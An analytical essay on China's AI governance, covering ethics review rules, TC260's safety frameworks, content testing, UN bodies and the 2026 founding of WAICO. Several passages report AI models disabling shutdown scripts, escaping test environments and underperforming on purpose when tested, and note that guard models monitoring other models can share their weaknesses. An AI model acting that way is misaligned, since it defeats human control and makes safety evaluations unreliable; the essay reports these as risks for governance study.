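China was already building an ethics review system. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces it to government opinions from 2022 and trial measures from 2023, which make institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. In spring 2026, ten Chinese agencies extended the system with trial measures specifically for AI. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health needs a further review by experts, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction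 Services*.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a note to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* that ethics committees of this kind must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The "ethical concerns" that point 8 promises to address could include both physical and political risks.

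Point 10 encourages the use of AI to guard against AI risks. A company might use one model to screen another's answers, detect fake videos or monitor what an AI agent does on a network. Automated checks are sensible because human reviewers cannot read millions of outputs a day. But a guard model may have the same weaknesses as the model it monitors, so one trick can defeat both, and Point 10 does not call for anyone to check the guard model. China's standards committee TC260 also wants better detection of AI-generated content for a political purpose, as a defence against "cognitive warfare". A system that recognises foreign propaganda can be retrained fairly easily to detect dissent within China.

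### How China filled the gaps at home

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, two months before Xi's speech. A company whose public chatbot could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules do not cover models that a company builds but does not release to the public. They answer some of the questions left open in point 5, but the assessment is triggered by a chatbot's potential influence on opinion rather than its ability to design weapons or attack networks.

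At TC260's standards week in November 2023, Gao Lin proposed using the Initiative as a guide for standards, according to SESEC. TC260 published the first version of its Framework ten months later. One passage in the Framework repeats the Initiative's point 5 almost word for word, then adds that developers should register systems above a certain computing threshold or in particular industries. The passage gives no figure for the threshold and no list of risk levels.

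TC260's document implementing the Initiative repeats the complaint in point 4 about supply chains. It uses the word "maliciously" in both Chinese and English, whereas the Initiative uses it only in Chinese. A few pages later, the document says that models Chinese developers supply abroad should comply with export controls, so it accepts such controls when China imposes them.

The second version, of September 2025, does define risk levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The model in the earlier example would score high on intelligence and, after a worldwide release, on scale, but its use would vary by customer. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*,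 find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

The treatment of human control changed even more. In 2024 TC260 put loss of control last in its list of risks, saying that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize power from humans. In 2025 it put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision and says developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This advice brought back something very like Zhang's "stop button", which the Initiative had left out.

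TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It no longer treats loss of control as a distant prospect, and describes industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and of others that broke out of test environments into real computer systems. Some models performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test. This is a serious problem for point 5, because a risk level based on a test is unreliable if the model can deliberately lower its score.

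In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says testing should combine company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data centre of the Cyberspace Administration, admits in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, or to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

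A bad result still has weak consequences. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains that the framework's third version is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

China still makes binding AI rules one subject at a time, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision". Rules on AI companions, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins notes that they contain thresholds of 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, so scale now matters in binding law as well as in TC260's advice. A new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

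It would be easy to credit the Initiative with all of this, but only some of the documents have a stated link to it.

| Chinese document | Connection with the Initiative |
| --- | --- |
| Personal information law (2021), generative AI rules (August 2023) | None possible, since both came first; some shared wording |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | TC260 states that it implements the Initiative |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | The official announcement of version 3.0 says the same of this version |
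| Framework 3.0 (2026) | No mention in the preface, but the Chinese phrase on human control is identical |
| AI ethics measures (2026) | Resemble point 8; they grew out of the 2022 and 2023 ethics rules |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Resemble point 5 in treating larger services differently |

The announcement is Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Initiative also appears in advisory work. For example, the preface to a December 2024 report on risk governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, quotes the Initiative's call for safer and more controllable AI. The stated links are to guidance and research. The binding rules have a separate history in Chinese law, and China would probably have adopted most of them without the Initiative.

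### Common ground or content control

Huang thought in 2023 that the testing language in point 5 was consistent with American, British and EU proposals, and that shared security concerns offered the best chance of cooperation. More evidence now supports this view. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes testing for dangerous capabilities before release as the strongest point of agreement between the United States and China. It cites a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, that requires such tests. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's own call in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control".

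Sceptics argue that Chinese testing mainly protects the Party's control of information. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy and discrimination have been secondary concerns. TC260's February 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services, for example, list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

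Tests for catastrophic risk have much less official force. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not test models itself. Some of its members tested for risks ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term.

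The sceptics are right about what China has enforced so far. Companies must carry out content tests to do business, but tests for weapons or loss of control are mostly advisory. The rules on AI companions are a partial exception. Their draft targeted addiction and psychological harm, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a move well beyond content control. China is not unusual in leaving the gravest risks to voluntary measures. The American testing framework of June 2026 is also voluntary, and the order behind it rejects mandatory licensing.

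Shared wording could still support practical cooperation if governments assessed weapons risks separately from political content. Laboratories in Beijing and London could run the same test for help with biological weapons and compare the results. A single score for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", would be much less useful, because a foreign government could not tell whether the model had refused to help with a pathogen or to discuss Tiananmen.

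## Developing countries and the United Nations: from the 2023 text to a new organisation in 2026

Points 9 and 11 are about who should write the international rules on AI. Point 9 calls for wide participation, consensus (协商一致) and gradual progress. Countries should keep track of the technology, assess risks, share best practices and involve multiple "stakeholders", a UN term that covers companies, researchers and civil groups as well as governments. They should do this while fully respecting the differences between their policies.

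In UN practice, consensus means that a text passes if no state objects. This prevents large countries from overruling a small one, but it also lets a single government block a decision. That government can justify its objection by citing the clause on national differences and defending censorship or face recognition in public places as a national practice.

Point 11 calls for more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries, and for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries. It also calls for assistance to developing countries but does not specify who would provide it or how much. In the last sentence of the point, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

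Point 11 commits China to very little, since it does not specify the institution's powers, its members or a date. A Chinese delegate could attend the talks, oppose every draft and still act in line with the text. The idea of an institution did not originate with Beijing. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI in July 2023, at the Security Council meeting where Zhang spoke for China. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model.

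### Training before institutions

Eight days after Xi announced the Initiative, Guterres set up an advisory body of experts on AI, with two Chinese members. The experts discussed an international AI agency and, in their final report of September 2024, decided not to recommend one yet. They proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments.

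States agreed more easily on assistance to developing countries. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese draft resolution on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, equipment and advice that let a country do a job for itself. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. In March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

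China's foreign ministry described the July resolution in the Initiative's terms: people-centred, AI for good, and more representation and voice for developing countries. The resolution also favours an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This is a much milder version of point 4, without its criticism of exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures. The milder wording helps to explain why the United States could support the resolution. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is not binding.

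Foreign minister Wang Yi followed it in September 2024 with China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan, which no other government had to adopt, has five aims and ten actions. One action is to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, the first numerical target for point 11's promise of assistance. In December, China and Zambia started a group of friends at the UN, an informal caucus of states, to promote AI capacity-building.

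### Two proposals on one day

On 26 July 2025 the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a broader document, the thirteen-point *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). The plan describes AI as a potential "international public good", treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and supports both the scientific panel and the dialogue. It also repeats the Initiative's themes of respect for sovereignty, AI for good and help for developing countries.

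The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, later abbreviated to WAICO. Beijing was backing the UN as the main channel while proposing a separate body. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

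The General Assembly set up the UN panel and dialogue a month later, on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. It had already agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from July, limits both to the non-military domain, so neither can address the sentence on armed forces in point 3 of the Initiative.

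The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they do not prescribe policy. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, which modestly provides the representation that point 11 calls for. The dialogue is a meeting where governments and other stakeholders discuss cooperation and share best practices, much as point 9 suggests. Guterres launched it in New York in September 2025, and the resolution scheduled sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect laboratories, license models or give orders to governments.

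The United States opposed even this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by a large majority over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). American opposition to UN bodies on AI predates the founding of WAICO, so Beijing's sponsorship cannot be the only reason the United States stayed out of it.

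### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi had promoted WAICO at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. On 17 July 2026, the day after governments signed its founding agreement, he announced its creation at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports a speech worded much like the Initiative. Xi called for a people-centred approach, AI for good, help for the Global South and recognition of the UN's important role. Where the Initiative opposed "unilateral coercive measures", he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI".

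The new part was a set of specific offers:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars over five years;
- AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather warning system that uses AI.

The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries if they are divided equally. Eight trained officials could help a small regulator in Togo but would hardly affect Indonesia's AI workforce. Some places are on seminars, so many of the courses may also be short. Still, point 11 had no figures, and a government can now count the places and complain if they do not appear.

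### What WAICO is

The agreement of 16 July 2026 sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists its principles as the purposes of the UN Charter, a people-centred approach, and "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The last of these is the Belt and Road slogan that appears in the Initiative's third paragraph.

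SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains how the organisation should work. Any state can join. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create working groups and admit non-member states or intergovernmental organisations as observers.

WAICO has three priorities: training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact. The guidelines that Ma put first in 2025 are not among them, although the organisation's aims still include safe and ethical AI. WAICO now puts development ahead of rule-making, which fits point 11 of the Initiative better than the word "governance" in its title.

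The 29 original signatories include China. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses SESEC's regions, which place Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
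| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent by ordinary figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

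The list includes no G7 country or European Union member. India, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are also absent, and India is the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation that did not sign. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai opening ceremony. WAICO has a large following among developing countries, but it does not represent all of them.

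By November the number of founding members had risen to 38, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026), though Guo did not name the newest member. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had ratified the agreement. Guo said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying it and that ratification showed its commitment to "getting the organization up and running", so WAICO was evidently not yet in full operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, and its foreign ministry was to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

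Neither the Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement nor SESEC's covers the voting rules, the members' dues or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. These details will largely determine whether members get the "equal rules" of point 11. The other members could outvote China if the Council decides by majority, but if it decides by consensus, as point 9 would suggest, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Lesotho. The budget may matter more than the voting rule, because a Secretariat in Shanghai that depends on Chinese money would find it hard to ignore China's wishes.

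### Does WAICO carry out point 11?

Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and gave Beijing its most useful endorsement the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. This second remark supports wider participation in general, but it does not establish WAICO as the forum for it.

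The Chinese case starts from the need for better AI governance. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* argues that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, that developing countries are badly under-represented in it, and that cooperation is urgent. CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as multilateralism in practice and a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. On this view, WAICO provides the assistance that point 11 promised, and its founding agreement commits it to the UN Charter.

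The argument from need is strong, but the argument from fragmentation is weaker because a new organisation adds another body alongside the UN panel and dialogue, the OECD's work on AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and a series of AI summits. WAICO would reduce fragmentation only if it took over some of their work or coordinated them, and it has no authority to do either.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He does not expect it to replace existing bodies, or think China needs it to. An organisation that convenes governments, trains officials and coordinates research gradually shapes what people accept as good practice, and its members can then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. Caster also argues that China prefers the parts of the UN system where only states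 decide over those where companies and civil society groups take part.

The membership rules support Caster on that last point. WAICO's members are states, and its observers are states or intergovernmental organisations. Companies and civil groups may be able to join its working groups, but SESEC's account mentions no separate status for them. Point 9 of the Initiative called for the active participation of multiple stakeholders, so WAICO provides for narrower participation than the Initiative did.

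WAICO could have its own treaty and still seek to join the UN system. The World Health Organization, which also has its own founding treaty, did so through an agreement under the UN Charter. The Chinese ministry's summary mentions no such agreement for WAICO, however, and describes the organisation as independent. China itself also proposed WAICO and invited others to sign, whereas point 11 envisages discussions at the UN about whether to create an institution and what it should do.

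The names also differ, since point 11 refers to an institution for AI *governance* (治理机构) and WAICO is an organisation for *cooperation* (合作组织). WAICO fits the promise of assistance well, but it is not the institution described in the last sentence of point 11, and the UN discussions have not produced one. China has not broken its word, because it promised only to support those discussions and has voted for their results.

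Developing countries that join WAICO will have more "voice" in how it trains people and shares technology, but they will gain no say over American developers, whose government has not joined. None of the three priorities gives them power over Chinese developers either.

### An open club

Point 4 opposes only groups formed to obstruct other countries' development of AI. WAICO does not fit that description, because any state can join and its main work is training. Critics could call it exclusive because it has no leading Western member, but that alone does not meet the test in point 4. By the same test, the G7's talks on AI are not an exclusive group merely because China does not take part. Beijing would have to show that the G7 countries use the talks to obstruct other countries' development of AI.

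The two sides also overlap. SESEC describes WAICO as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now hosts. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Caster nevertheless regards Serbia's signature as a wake-up call for Europe, because a European state has given early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance. The Serbian government may simply want Chinese technology and membership of both organisations.

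Although membership is open, countries that join later accept an agreement that others wrote, and China is technically far ahead of most other members. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks standards are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. If a ministry builds its services on a free Chinese model, those services can take on the model's slant, as happened with the Ugandan chatbot, whether or not any Council has approved it. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion, and the models were already being widely downloaded before WAICO existed. However, a download count is weak evidence of how many governments depend on them.

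Blablová also doubts that WAICO does much more than group together projects China already runs with individual countries. Xi's offers fit this view, since China made them in its own name and could have delivered them without a new organisation. Blablová thinks WAICO could add a standing group of states that support China's positions at the UN. In August 2026, Blablová wrote that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work.

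Blablová's analysis also suggests how WAICO could help countries that rely on Chinese models. It cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. These countries would benefit directly if WAICO pushed its members and Chinese developers towards stricter safety tests. WAICO's aims allow for such work, but none of the offers Xi made in Shanghai funds it.
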